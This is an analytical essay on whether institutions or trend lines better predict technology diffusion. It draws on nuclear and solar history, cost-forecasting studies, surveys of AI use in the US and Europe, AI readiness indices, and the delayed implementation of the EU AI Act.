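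The sociologist John Campbell, in *Collapse of an Industry* (1988), attributes the failure of nuclear power in the United States to how the country organises its government and its electricity companies. A plant needed one licence for construction and another for operation, and opponents could contest both in hearings and in court. Dozens of utilities, many of them private, ordered plants of differing designs, so regulators had to review much of each plant from scratch. The utilities borrowed from private investors, and state commissions could refuse to let them recover the cost from customers. At 12% interest, each year of delay would add $240 million to the debt of a utility that had borrowed $2 billion for an unfinished plant. In France, opponents had few chances to stop a plant. A single state-owned company, Électricité de France, ordered long series of similar reactors from one manufacturer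 and borrowed with state backing.

Construction costs also differed between countries. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose sharply in the United States, rose much more slowly in several other countries, and fell in South Korea. They conclude that rising costs are not inherent to nuclear technology. Their figures exclude interest during construction, so they omit the extra financing costs caused by American delays.

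Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell (2021) tested whether such explanations hold more widely in *Failing the formative phase*. They studied 79 countries that had a grid large enough for a reactor and had shown some interest in one, using logistic regression to estimate the odds that a country would connect its first sizeable commercial reactor in any given year from 1950 to 2018.

| Feature of the country | Odds of a first reactor |
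|---|---|
| Rapid growth in electricity demand | More than 10 times higher |
| Heavy dependence on imported fuel | 3 times higher |
| Larger economy (by one standard deviation) | 2 times higher |
| Foreign policy closer to that of the United States | 50% higher |
| More liberalised electricity market | 50% lower |

Economic factors were the strongest predictors of nuclear power's spread. Democracy had no clear effect, and major accidents such as Chernobyl had only a minor one. Brutschin and colleagues conclude that nuclear power stopped spreading mainly because it ran out of countries with both the need and the means to build it. Market structure did matter, though, because a utility in a competitive market can't count on customers to pay for a plant over several decades. Power Magazine's *The Diffusion of Nuclear Technology* reports a German institute's finding that none of the world's 674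 reactors began as a private investment in such a market.

The study covers only first reactors, and France and the United States both built theirs early, so it doesn't settle the question about those two countries. The odds describe the data the team used to fit the model, so they aren't an out-of-sample test.

### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes a yearly *World Energy Outlook*. For years its best-known scenario assumed that governments would keep their current policies and renew them when they expired. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how, under that assumption, each edition showed yearly solar installations staying at about their current level, and the next edition showed the same flat trend from a higher starting point.

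The 2015 edition projected that yearly solar additions would stay below their 2013 level until at least 2035, according to a campaign group's analysis in pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*. Market analysts then expected 55 to 60 GW of new solar capacity in 2015. Ten years later, the IEA expected almost 600 GW in a single year, as TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* reports. One of the IEA's 2025 scenarios still keeps additions near 540 GW a year until 2035, though another has them rising to about 650 GW.

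The IEA defends these scenarios by saying they are not forecasts, as its head, Fatih Birol, does in PV Tech's *Economic and demographic trends to create opportunities for solar*. A scenario with fixed policies shows what would happen if governments did nothing new, so it can be right even if governments then do a great deal. This fairly answers the charge of bad forecasting, but it also shows why current laws are a poor basis for a forecast. In 2022 the IEA raised its actual forecast for renewable power to 76% above its forecast of two years earlier. It credited new policies and worries about energy security, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*. Cheaper panels had probably made such policies easier to adopt, so policy was partly following the technology.

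Projections of solar costs were wrong too. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections from nine energy and climate modeling teams. The average projection was that solar costs would fall by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and none projected a fall of as much as 6% a year. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. At the average projected rate, a system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020, but it actually cost about $20.

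A 2010 forecast was far more accurate using Wright's law, a simple rule that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Many of the energy models also used Wright's law, but their builders limited how fast solar could spread and set a floor below which its cost could not fall. Actual costs repeatedly fell below these floors. The builders had added the limits because they thought faster growth would be physically or socially implausible, but they had not measured the obstacles they were adjusting for, and the adjustment made their forecasts worse.

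Wright's law gives the cost of a technology for a given amount of production, so forecasting deployment also requires a forecast of production. For solar power, extending past growth would have worked well. The energy produced by solar panels grew by an average of 44% a year for thirty years, doubling about every 23 months.

### What separates the two

A forecaster could not have picked the more promising technology from growth rates alone. Nuclear output grew by 24% a year in the 1970s, according to the IAEA, and Way and colleagues note that solar and wind have recently grown about as fast. But the cost of solar kept falling, while the cost of nuclear power rose in many places. Cost is a technical measurement, so this difference seems to support trend-line forecasting, though a cost trend may already contain some of the information that an institutional variable would add. If Lovering and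 her co-authors are right, nuclear costs rose fastest where institutions handled construction badly.

Four features help explain why the costs diverged and why nuclear power was easier to stop. AI has some of each.

| Feature | Nuclear power | Solar power | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit size | A plant costs billions | A panel costs little | A subscription is cheap, a large data centre costs billions |
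| Modularity | Each plant is a long construction project | Factories turn out millions of identical panels | Copies of a model are identical and new versions appear within months |
| Licences | Every plant needs one | Few for a roof, more for a solar farm | None for most office work, but required for many medical uses |
| Concentrated opponents | Residents and campaigners near one site | Some electricity companies | Licensed professions, publishers, neighbours of data centres |

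Manufacturers learn faster when they build a technology in small units. A gigawatt of solar capacity, roughly that of one nuclear reactor, takes about 2.5 million 400-watt panels, so the manufacturer has many chances to correct mistakes before it has made that many. Small units also give opponents no single site to protest or challenge in court.

An office chatbot resembles a solar panel, and its use may well follow a trend. Software that decides which patients to treat first is closer to a reactor, because a regulator must approve it and an organised profession may resist it. Data centres also resemble power plants, and forecasters who predict capability by extending the trend in training compute are assuming that companies will keep getting permits, electricity and finance for ever larger buildings.

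With only two cases, though, we can't tell which of the four features made the difference, and it is easy to pick features that fit once we know the outcome, so we need to look at more technologies.

### Lobbies and twenty technologies

In *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2009) tested how concentrated opponents affect the spread of new technologies, using data on 20 technologies in 23 countries over two centuries. They had no direct measure of lobbying, so they looked for a pattern that lobbying would produce.

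Their model has a legislator who can impose heavy regulation on a new technology, and a producer of the old technology who can pay for it. The legislator values each period in office at b. Raising barriers has an immediate political cost S, and it reduces the weight the legislator can put on each of two later periods from 1 to β, because voters may throw the legislator out. If the old producer stands to make a profit of Π from the delay, it can afford to buy the barriers when

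Π ≥ 2b(1 − β) + S

Suppose b is 10, S is 2 and Π is 5. In a democracy where β is 0.7, the barriers cost 8, which the old producer can't afford. In a dictatorship where β is 1, they cost only 2, so the old producer can afford them and the new technology is delayed.

Political resistance from an old industry matters only if its technology is a close competitor to the new one. The telegraph cut the time to send a page from Chicago to New York from ten days to five minutes, and no plausible regulation could have made couriers competitive again. Telephones were less than three times as fast as telegrams at the tasks that Comin and Hobijn examined, so telegraph companies had a reason to resist. The old industry must also be concentrated, because producers in a very competitive market have no spare profits to spend on politicians.

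In nineteenth-century China, junk owners opposed railways, as did officials who profited from shipping rice along the canals. Officials refused permits, and opponents blew up bridges. By 1899 China had 829 kilometres of track, while Spain had 13 times as much in about a nineteenth of the area. Spain and Portugal also had undemocratic governments for much of the period, but they had no navigable rivers and so no canal lobby. Belgium had canals and a more democratic government, and it built railways quickly.

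For the statistical test, Comin and Hobijn used a 2006 version of the data to compare each technology's spread across countries, allowing for income, schooling and electricity production. If lobbying matters, political institutions should have a larger effect on technologies that have a close competitor than on those that don't. They found this for all four institutions they measured. Democracy and effective courts helped technologies with a close competitor more than other technologies, while military rule and legislatures with more freedom to act on their own held them back more. Many people would count a legislature's freedom to act as a good institution, but legislators who answer to fewer other bodies are cheaper to lobby.

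Comin and Hobijn attributed 50% of the variation in how far technologies with close competitors had spread to lobbying. They divided a "dispersion" of 0.46 by a variance of 0.9 to get this figure. If the 0.46 is a standard deviation, it should be squared first, which lowers the share to about 24%. Either way, the percentage covers only differences between countries, because Comin and Hobijn had already removed each technology's average level in each period.

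There are other reasons for caution. The measure of the courts comes from 1980 to 1983 but is applied to technologies as old as the steamship. After allowing for fixed differences between countries in how they treat the two groups of technologies, the estimated effect of democracy fell by about half, though the effect of legislative freedom remained. All 23 countries are now rich, so the data leave out China and most other places where lobbies may have done the most damage.

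For AI, the study suggests looking at what each product replaces. A country's political institutions should matter little for tools that do something new, but much more where AI competes closely with a well-organised group such as notaries or radiologists. An index that averages all uses of AI could hide this difference.

### How far a cost trend reaches

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how quickly trend forecasts go wrong. They collected cost data on 66 technologies, from transistors to beer. For many past dates, they estimated the trend from the previous few years, extended it by up to 20 years, and compared the result with actual costs. When they estimated each trend from five years of data, this produced 6,391 forecasts.

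They treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is that year's surprise, whose typical size is K. Surprises last. If a shortage makes solar panels dearer this year, the forecast for every later year starts from the higher price. With m years of data, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is

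K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term in the formula comes from surprises that accumulate after the forecast, and the second, which grows faster, comes from misjudging the trend. With five years of data, the typical error after ten years is five times the error after one year, and after twenty years it is nine times. Having 16 years of data instead of five would cut the ten-year error by about a quarter. Real errors grew with time much as the formula implies, but squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts, because a good year tends to follow another good year. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the model matched the record well.

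Historical data can be used to attach realistic odds to a forecast. One forecast, based on 33 years of data on solar panels, was that prices would probably keep falling by about 10% a year, with a 5% chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

This is impressive for a method that uses no information about policy, companies or engineering. However, Farmer and Lafond tested it only on the 53 technologies whose costs had clearly been falling. Nuclear electricity was one of the 13 they dropped, because its cost had been rising. The results therefore show that trends tend to continue in technologies already known to be improving, but a forecaster in 1965 couldn't have used them to predict whether nuclear power would improve. Extrapolating the trend would still have helped to forecast nuclear costs later on. For several decades, expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too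 low by a factor of about three.

Technologies that improve faster are harder to predict. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by more than half in an average year, the fastest fall in the sample, but a one-year forecast could typically be off by a factor of 2.3. METR's time horizon has been growing faster than sequencing costs fell. Nobody has shown that the same relation holds for AI capability, but the pattern in other technologies is a reason to put wide margins around even a one-year forecast.

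Adding a second variable has improved forecasts surprisingly little. In a follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), forecasts based on cumulative production did only slightly better than those based on time alone. When one method was badly wrong, the other usually was too, and in the same direction. Way and colleagues warn that models with more inputs, such as patents and research spending, can overfit when data series are short, as they are for AI.

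### Skills and the rise of leading states

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that skills influence the spread of general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that many industries can use, more than cost does. On his account, a state gains most by spreading such a technology through its whole economy, which it can do without having invented it. To do this, it needs a large supply of ordinary engineers, along with schools and professional bodies that connect them to industry.

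Ding uses three industrial revolutions to test his theory against its main rival, the view of scholars such as George Modelski and William Thompson that states rise by dominating a few new industries. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding argues that this was because America trained many more mechanical engineers, who carried machine tools and standardised parts from one industry to the next. Japan never overtook the United States, although many people in the 1980s expected it to because it was so strong in consumer electronics and memory chips. Here Ding points to America's lead in training software engineers and in using computers across the economy. He also finds a statistical link between software skills and the spread of computers in a larger set of countries.

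The German and Japanese cases seem to count against the theory of leading industries. They are weaker evidence that skills made the difference, because the countries also differed in other ways. The United States had a bigger home market and more natural resources than Germany, and Japan suffered a financial crash. The economic historian Robert Allen's explanation of Britain's industrial revolution has little to do with training. He argues that high wages and cheap coal made it profitable to replace workers with machines. Skills may also be partly a result of diffusion, since colleges teach what employers already use. It is also easier to identify a period's general-purpose technology in hindsight.

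If Ding is right, a forecaster who wants to know which country will gain most from AI should pay more attention to how many people in each country can fit it into ordinary businesses than to which country has the best model. Like other measures that change slowly, engineering education is much less useful for predicting when the gains will come.

### A theory that rested on one country

In *Varieties of Capitalism* (2001), the political economists Peter Hall and David Soskice proposed that national institutions determine what kind of innovation a country is good at. In "liberal" market economies such as the United States and Britain, companies can hire and fire easily and raise money on the stock market. Hall and Soskice expected this to favour radical innovation, which creates new kinds of products. In "coordinated" economies such as Germany, workers stay longer and banks are more willing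 to wait for a return, so they expected companies there to be better at steadily improving what they already make.

They supported this theory with patents from Germany and the United States. The two countries specialised in different fields in a way that fitted the theory, with Americans strong in areas like biotechnology and Germans in mechanical engineering.

Mark Zachary Taylor tested the claim in *Empirical Evidence Against Varieties of Capitalism's Theory of Technological Innovation* (2004). He used patents from many more countries over several decades, and judged how radical an invention was partly by how often later patents cited it. The liberal economies' inventions looked more radical as a group, as predicted, only when the United States was included.

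Hall and Soskice had a plausible mechanism and real data, but a comparison of two countries can't separate the effect of institutions from the effects of the countries' other differences. The contrast between French and American nuclear power has the same weakness. Many studies of AI would have it too, because the United States is also an outlier in AI, with most of the leading companies and much of the investment. A researcher who finds that some institution predicts success in AI should repeat the analysis without the United States. In a study of companies that train the most capable models, that would leave China and very few other cases.

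## Do institutions explain which countries and firms use AI?

A worker in Milan and a worker in Chicago can subscribe to ChatGPT for about the same price and get the same model. If one of them uses it more at work, AI capability can't be the reason. The gap in use between Europe and the United States is therefore a good place to look for the influence of institutions.

### The gap between the United States and Europe

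*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries in mid-2025 and again in January and February 2026. In the second round, 43% of American workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. The European figures ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in the United Kingdom. Americans spent 5.2% of all working hours using AI, about twice the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than three times the share in Germany, France and Italy. The most common use was writing messages, which needs no licence, so approval rules can't explain much of the difference.

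Part of the gap exists because Americans and Europeans do different jobs. Bick and colleagues measured that part with an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which estimates how many Europeans would use AI if they kept their own jobs and backgrounds but used it at the same rate as similar Americans.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of American workers have office jobs and 40% have manual jobs, and that 60% of the office workers and 20% of the manual workers use AI. Overall, 44% use it. Suppose also that in a European country 40% of workers have office jobs and 60% have manual jobs, and that 50% of the office workers and 15% of the manual workers use AI. Overall, 29% use it. If the European workers used AI at American rates for each kind of job, 36% would use it. The mix of jobs accounts for 8 points of the 15-point gap between the two countries, and lower use among people with the same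 kind of job accounts for the other 7.

The real calculation covers age, education, sex, occupation, industry and firm size together. Across both rounds combined, AI use in the six European countries averaged 10.9 points below the American level, and these characteristics account for about 55% of that gap. Occupation, industry and firm size account for twice as much of the gap as demographics do. The share explained varies widely by country. These characteristics account for all of Sweden's gap but none of Britain's, because Britain's mix of jobs and workers favours AI use more than America's does.

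Some of the remaining gap seems to arise inside larger organisations. In workplaces with fewer than ten employees, Americans were not systematically ahead of Europeans. The gap was also smaller outside work, where American workers' rate of use was 11% to 41% higher than European rates, compared with 18% to 68% at work. If the gap existed simply because Americans were keener on AI, or because the tools worked better in English, we would expect it to be similar in small firms and at home.

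### Management and encouragement

Management is the best candidate explanation for what happens inside those organisations. In the World Management Survey, researchers interview managers and score how well their firms are run. Across nine countries, Bick and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between these scores and the share of firms that use AI to produce goods or services. The scores come from 2013 and 2014, so the recent spread of AI can't have caused them. However, they cover only manufacturing, and with so few countries, a 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.37 to 0.96 by the usual formula.

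The result doesn't seem to depend on the United States, which is often an outlier in studies of technology. Across eight other countries, the correlation between management scores and the use of AI for any business purpose was 0.81.

Comparisons between firms in the same country are more convincing than comparisons between countries, because the firms share a government and a national income. In a British government survey from 2023, 2% of the worst-managed tenth of firms used AI, compared with 20% of the best-managed tenth. Better-managed firms were still more likely to use AI after the statisticians allowed for size, age, industry and region.

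Bick and colleagues also asked workers whether their employers reward and promote people for good performance and deal with poor performance. Workers whose employers scored one standard deviation higher on these questions were 9.6 percentage points more likely to use AI. But this difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for whether employers encouraged workers to use AI, gave them tools and trained them. Well-managed firms seem to raise AI use by promoting it, not just by rewarding results and leaving workers to find their own methods.

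Employer encouragement made the largest difference to whether workers used AI. Among workers who received neither tools nor training, 47% of those whose employer encouraged them used AI, compared with 10% of those who were not encouraged. Tools alone raised the figure from 10% to 21%. AI training made no clear difference after the researchers allowed for encouragement and tools. In the United States, 42% of employees had both encouragement and tools, compared with 17% in France and 16% in Italy.

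After adding encouragement to the earlier characteristics in the decomposition, Bick and colleagues could account for more than 95% of the gap with the United States in five of the six European countries, and for 67% in Britain. Within each country, demographics, jobs and firm size explain 16% to 19% of the variation in AI use among workers, and adding encouragement raises that share to between 42% and 47%.

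These numbers are impressive, but encouraging people to use AI is closely tied to their using it. An employer may begin to encourage a tool because staff already rely on it, and workers who use AI may be more likely to notice that their employer approves. Brookings' *Mind the gap* (2026), a summary of the research, says management practices drove most of the gap. Bick and colleagues are more careful, calling their evidence correlational and leaving open whether good management and the promotion of AI both reflect some deeper trait of a firm.

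A forecaster can use a predictor that isn't a cause, but it has to be available before the outcome. Bick and colleagues asked about encouragement in both rounds, so someone could test whether AI use grew fastest in the countries and industries where employers had encouraged it most in 2025.

The strongest predictor in this research is how private employers manage their staff. A firm's promotion rules are institutions in a broad sense, but they are not part of regulatory capacity, lab governance, talent mobility or state-industry ties, so a forecaster who followed only those four variables would have missed this predictor.

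### What holds European firms back

*Artificial Intelligence* (Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey, 2026), a working paper from the Productivity Institute in Britain, covers 24 industries in 15 EU countries between 2021 and 2025. It focuses on "extensive" use, meaning that a firm uses at least three types of AI, such as speech recognition and text generation. The average share of such firms rose from about 3% to 15% over the period.

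The study's method removes the effect of anything that raises or lowers AI use equally in all of a country's industries, including national income. It tests whether, say, Italian retailers use less AI than one would expect from Italian firms in general and from retailers in general. This approach avoids confusing institutions with wealth, but can't show whether a generally competent government increases AI use.

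Industries that had invested more in management and computer skills before the period began went on to use more AI. An industry one standard deviation higher in organisational capital, which mostly reflects investment in managerial skill, was 0.18 standard deviations higher in extensive AI use. The figure for computer training and specialist staff was 0.20. The effects are modest, but they support the link between management and AI use with a different measure of management.

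Labour law is the same for all of a country's industries, so Cette and colleagues checked whether strict rules on hiring and firing hindered AI use more in industries where workers change jobs often. They found this for how extensively AI was used, but not clearly for how many firms used any AI. Industries that buy a lot from heavily regulated suppliers, such as energy and communications, also used somewhat less AI. Rules for digital markets were also associated with less AI use, but countries differ so little on that measure that Cette and colleagues treat the result as only indicative.

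The finding on labour law makes it harder to separate the effects of private management from those of the state. Bick and colleagues' management index includes a question about whether employers act when someone consistently performs poorly. Where the law makes dismissal slow and expensive, even a good manager may do less about poor performance, so some of the measured difference in management could be due to the law.

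Cette and colleagues also used the reasons firms gave for not adopting AI. The last two columns of the table show how many standard deviations extensive use fell when each type of reason was one standard deviation more common.

| Obstacle | Firms naming it | 2021–2024 average | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor fit: lack of expertise or data, incompatible equipment, no use for AI | nearly 20% | no clear link | 0.27 |
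| Legal uncertainty, privacy and ethics | about 10% | 0.16 | no clear link |
| Cost | about 4% | 0.11 | no clear link |

In the earlier years, legal worries and cost distinguished the industries that used little AI from those that used a lot. By 2025, poor fit distinguished them instead, although more firms than before were complaining about legal uncertainty. Perhaps firms worried about the law while AI was new to them, then discovered the practical difficulties when they tried to use it. The obstacles tend to occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. Still, a forecaster who fitted a model to the years up to 2024 would have focused on the wrong obstacles in 2025.

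A much simpler forecast, that countries would keep their earlier ranking, would have predicted the order of European countries quite well. Bick and colleagues report that the rank correlation between countries' AI use in different years was above 0.8 throughout 2021 to 2025, so the countries that led at the start mostly still led at the end. The standard deviation between countries doubled, from 4.9 to 10 percentage points, but the EU average rose from 8% to 20%, so the differences did not grow relative to the average. This is roughly what would happen if a common trend multiplied AI use by a similar factor in every country, enlarging the differences that already existed.

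### Public governance and income

The evidence that the state matters is stronger when researchers compare whole countries. In the Milken Institute's *Examining the Gap Between AI Use and Impact*, a score for countries' institutions explains 71.6% of the variation in the share of businesses that have moved beyond basic uses of AI. About a fifth of firms have done so in Belgium, Ireland and the United Kingdom, which score highly, compared with about a tenth in Greece and Poland. The components of the score most strongly linked with deeper use were transparency and public governance, which include control of corruption and government effectiveness.

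The share of firms that use AI at all seems to depend less on institutions. The surveys behind the analysis, by the consultancy Strand Partners and Amazon Web Services, found that 42% of firms in Europe, 38% in Mexico and 35% in India use AI. Institutions plausibly matter more for deeper use, because a firm can try a chatbot without trusting the courts but may want more assurance before it rebuilds its main operations around a supplier's system.

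However, the 71.6% comes from a simple regression on about 18 countries and doesn't account for income. Richer countries tend to have better institutions, and Bick and colleagues found that their firms use more AI. The institutional score correlates at 0.85 with deeper AI use. Suppose, for illustration, that income correlates at 0.8 with deeper use and at 0.85 with the institutional score. Income alone would then explain 64% of the variation, and adding the institutional score would raise this by only 10 percentage points, to 74%.

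The comparison can't separate public governance from private management either. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Why Does AI Adoption Differ So Much across Countries?* (2026), Poland and Greece have the lowest AI use and are among the countries with the lowest management scores, so they contribute to both correlations. Telling the two explanations apart would require countries with good managers and bad governments, or the reverse, and a sample this small is unlikely to contain many.

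Data from AI companies cover more countries. Anthropic (2026) reports that income per person explains well how Claude use differs between countries. In the September 2025 edition of the same research, Anthropic found that Claude use was 4.6 times the level expected from the working-age population in Singapore and 0.2 times that level in Nigeria.

Income predicts AI use less well in some groups of countries than in others. In *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, Strauss (2026) reanalysed Anthropic's data on 114 countries. Across all of them, 1% higher income was associated with about 0.69% more use per person, so a country twice as rich would have about 61% more use. Among middle-income countries, the equivalent figures were 0.44% and 36%. Strauss concludes that middle-income countries use AI more than their wealth would predict, but the smaller figures alone show only that income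 differences among these countries are associated with smaller differences in use. Other factors may also explain use. Strauss suggests education, English and regulation, but tested only income.

Some rich countries also use AI much more or much less than their income would suggest. Israelis use Claude about three times as much as expected, and people in the Gulf states use it less than expected. Institutions might explain these exceptions, but one would first need to check whether they are real.

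### Which countries use AI the most?

Microsoft's figures for the Gulf differ from Anthropic's. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reports that, in Microsoft's data for the second quarter of 2026, 73.3% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI, the highest rate in the world. Singapore was second at 64.3%, and the global average was 18.8%. Anthropic counts only the use of its own models, so a country where people prefer a rival chatbot will seem to use less AI than it does.

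The United States ranks 21st on Microsoft's list. Its adoption rate was 33%, while France's was close to 50%, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese report on the same data. Bick and colleagues instead found American workers well ahead of French ones. Microsoft includes personal use and people without jobs, but personal use is unlikely to explain the reversal, because American workers in Bick and colleagues' study were ahead outside work too.

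Microsoft's estimation method may be part of the reason. Microsoft starts from anonymised activity on its own platforms and scales this up to represent each country's population. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that Microsoft uses the regional average for countries where it has too little data. Several countries in sub-Saharan Africa therefore have identical figures. An analyst who used these figures to test the effect of national institutions would find no effect among those countries, even if there was one.

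Surveys of firms also give different results. Bick and colleagues note that the share of German firms using AI was 26% in the EU's survey but 65% in a survey of senior executives. The executives' survey probably included too many large firms, and respondents first answered questions about their personal use of AI, which may have influenced their answers about the company.

These disagreements limit how accurate any predictor can be. An institutional index that ranked the United States ahead of France to match one dataset would be wrong in the other. Before comparing institutions with trends, a forecaster should decide whether the outcome is personal use, use at work or use in a firm's main operations, and then keep to one source.

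### AI readiness indices

An AI readiness index rates how well prepared a country is to use AI, based on factors such as skills, infrastructure, data and the quality of government. In *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?* (*Frontiers in Political Science*, July 2026), Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues tested how well such indices agree with one another and what else they are related to. Their main measure was the Government AI Readiness Index, which scores 193 governments out of 100.

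Across countries, one common factor accounted for about 76% of the variation in the Government AI Readiness Index and four other measures, so they mostly rank countries in the same way. Readiness also explained 82% of the variation in the United Nations' index of digital government, which covers online public services, telecommunications and education.

That second result is partly circular, because readiness indices count infrastructure and skills too. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and describe the result as alignment between measures, not as an explanation. Readiness correlated less strongly, at about 0.65, with political stability, which they regard as a more independent measure.

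They then looked at changes within countries from 2019 to 2023. They tested whether governments whose readiness had risen later improved their digital services more than others did, and whether services improved after a country adopted its first national AI strategy. Both effects were small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. So readiness distinguished well between countries but didn't predict when a country would improve.

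But the absence of an effect is weak evidence. The United Nations updates its index only every two years, and the researchers filled the years between with the previous value, so they had few changes to detect. Five years may also be too short for a strategy to work. The outcomes were digital services and other measures of government, so the study doesn't test whether readiness or a strategy leads more people or firms to use AI.

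A rough comparison with European data suggests that a government's readiness for AI is a poor predictor of how much firms in that country use it. Finland scored 77.4 on the Government AI Readiness Index in 2023, and France 76.1. Two years later, according to Cette and colleagues, more than 20% of Finnish firms were using at least three types of AI, compared with fewer than 10% in France. The share was also below 10% in Estonia, which Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues single out for its innovative digital government.

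## Does regulatory capacity predict which rules take effect and where AI is allowed?

Even if readiness scores are a poor guide to how much firms use AI, regulatory capacity may still help predict whether a government will apply its own rules on time and which AI products it will allow on the market. The European Union's AI Act is a good test because legislators set the dates for its rules years in advance but left much of the system for applying them to be built later.

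The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a few uses of AI, puts duties on providers of general-purpose models (such as the ones behind ChatGPT), and sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in hiring, education, policing and access to essential services, as well as AI that acts as a safety component in regulated products. The requirements for the first group were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but on 24 July the EU published an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, that postponed them to 2 December 2027.

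### The warning signs

Harmonised standards are meant to define compliance for companies that sell high-risk AI by turning general legal duties, such as keeping a system accurate, into specific technical requirements. These standards were late, and *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, also lists missing guidance and delays in appointing national authorities and the bodies that certify products.

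By 2 August 2025, each member state had to name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks the AI systems on sale and acts against unlawful ones, and at least one notifying authority, which approves the certifiers. A week before the deadline, most states were behind schedule, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*. In September, *Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses’ AI Act compliance* (Kroet, 2025) described Ireland as one of the few that were ready. The European Commission may start infringement proceedings against states that miss the deadline, according to its *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*.

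By 17 June 2026, nine of the 27 states had designated both kinds of authority, according to a tracker from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The tracker's country entries show that these were Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Another 12 states had a bill, an announcement or one of the two authorities, and the other six had designated no authority.

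The figure correctly counts legal designations but overstates how many states were ready. Denmark is among the nine because a 2025 law named its authorities. Yet B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Danish government still had not decided who would supervise the Act's transparency rules, which had just taken effect. A bill to settle this had lapsed when Denmark held an election in March.

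Other lists differ from the tracker. By late July, Latvia had notified the Commission of a national contact point, but the tracker puts it in the middle group. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) catalogues 72 authorities in 30 European countries, including some that the Commission's lists omit because notifications take time to appear there. A forecaster using designation as a predictor would have to use one list throughout.

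General measures of government quality would not have identified the nine. Hungary and Malta had designated their authorities while Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands were still working on legislation. Estonia had designated none, despite its extensive digital government.

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, had trouble hiring. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and well over 100 responsibilities, but no head of its safety unit or lead scientific adviser, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Its recent job advertisements offered $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at the top AI companies could earn seven figures. Applicants had to be European citizens and wait several months for a decision, and some took other jobs in the meantime.

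The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives most of the dates in this table.

| Step | Original date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | 2 May 2025 | Published 10 July 2025 |
| National authorities | 2 August 2025 | Nine of 27 states by June 2026 |
| Guidance on reporting serious incidents | August 2025 | Draft in September 2025, no final version by late July 2026 |
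| High-risk rules, listed uses | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules, regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

By September 2025, two months before the Commission proposed any postponement, a forecaster could have seen problems in the first three rows. A forecast based on the date in the statute would have been 16 months too early. Capability trends would not have helped, since models kept improving while the rules for using them were delayed. The EU had also set a precedent in 2023, when it extended the deadlines in its medical-device law partly because too few certifiers were ready.

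This is only one law, but its parts can be compared. The bans took effect on schedule in February 2025, as did the duties on general-purpose models in August 2025, and neither had to wait for harmonised standards. Most of the transparency rules also took effect on time, in August 2026, although many states lacked a complete set of authorities to enforce them. Missing standards therefore seem to predict postponement better than missing authorities do. Missing authorities are more likely to leave a rule in force with nobody to complain to. This happened in Denmark, where the chairman of the Data Ethics Council pointed out that a citizen who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain.

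### Was it lobbying?

Business groups asked for more time and got it. The Commission had proposed that the high-risk rules apply six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other tools were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, wanted the rules to apply on those two dates even if the standards were ready sooner, and the final regulation sets them as fixed dates.

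The delay also suited the Commission's campaign to make European business more competitive by cutting regulation. The Commission estimated that changing the timeline would save companies between €68 million and €204 million. It did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical, though some of those it consulted disagreed. Consumer and civil-society groups opposed the delay.

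Lobbying does not explain the whole pattern, though. CCIA Europe wanted companies to have a year to start marking AI-generated content from systems already on the market. The Commission proposed six months, and the final regulation allows four. Telecommunications companies also failed to get the high-risk rules delayed until a year after the standards were in place. Above all, the dates for the duties on general-purpose models did not change, although those duties fall on some of the richest companies in the world. One could reply that the high-risk rules affect far more European firms, which have more influence over European governments than OpenAI does.

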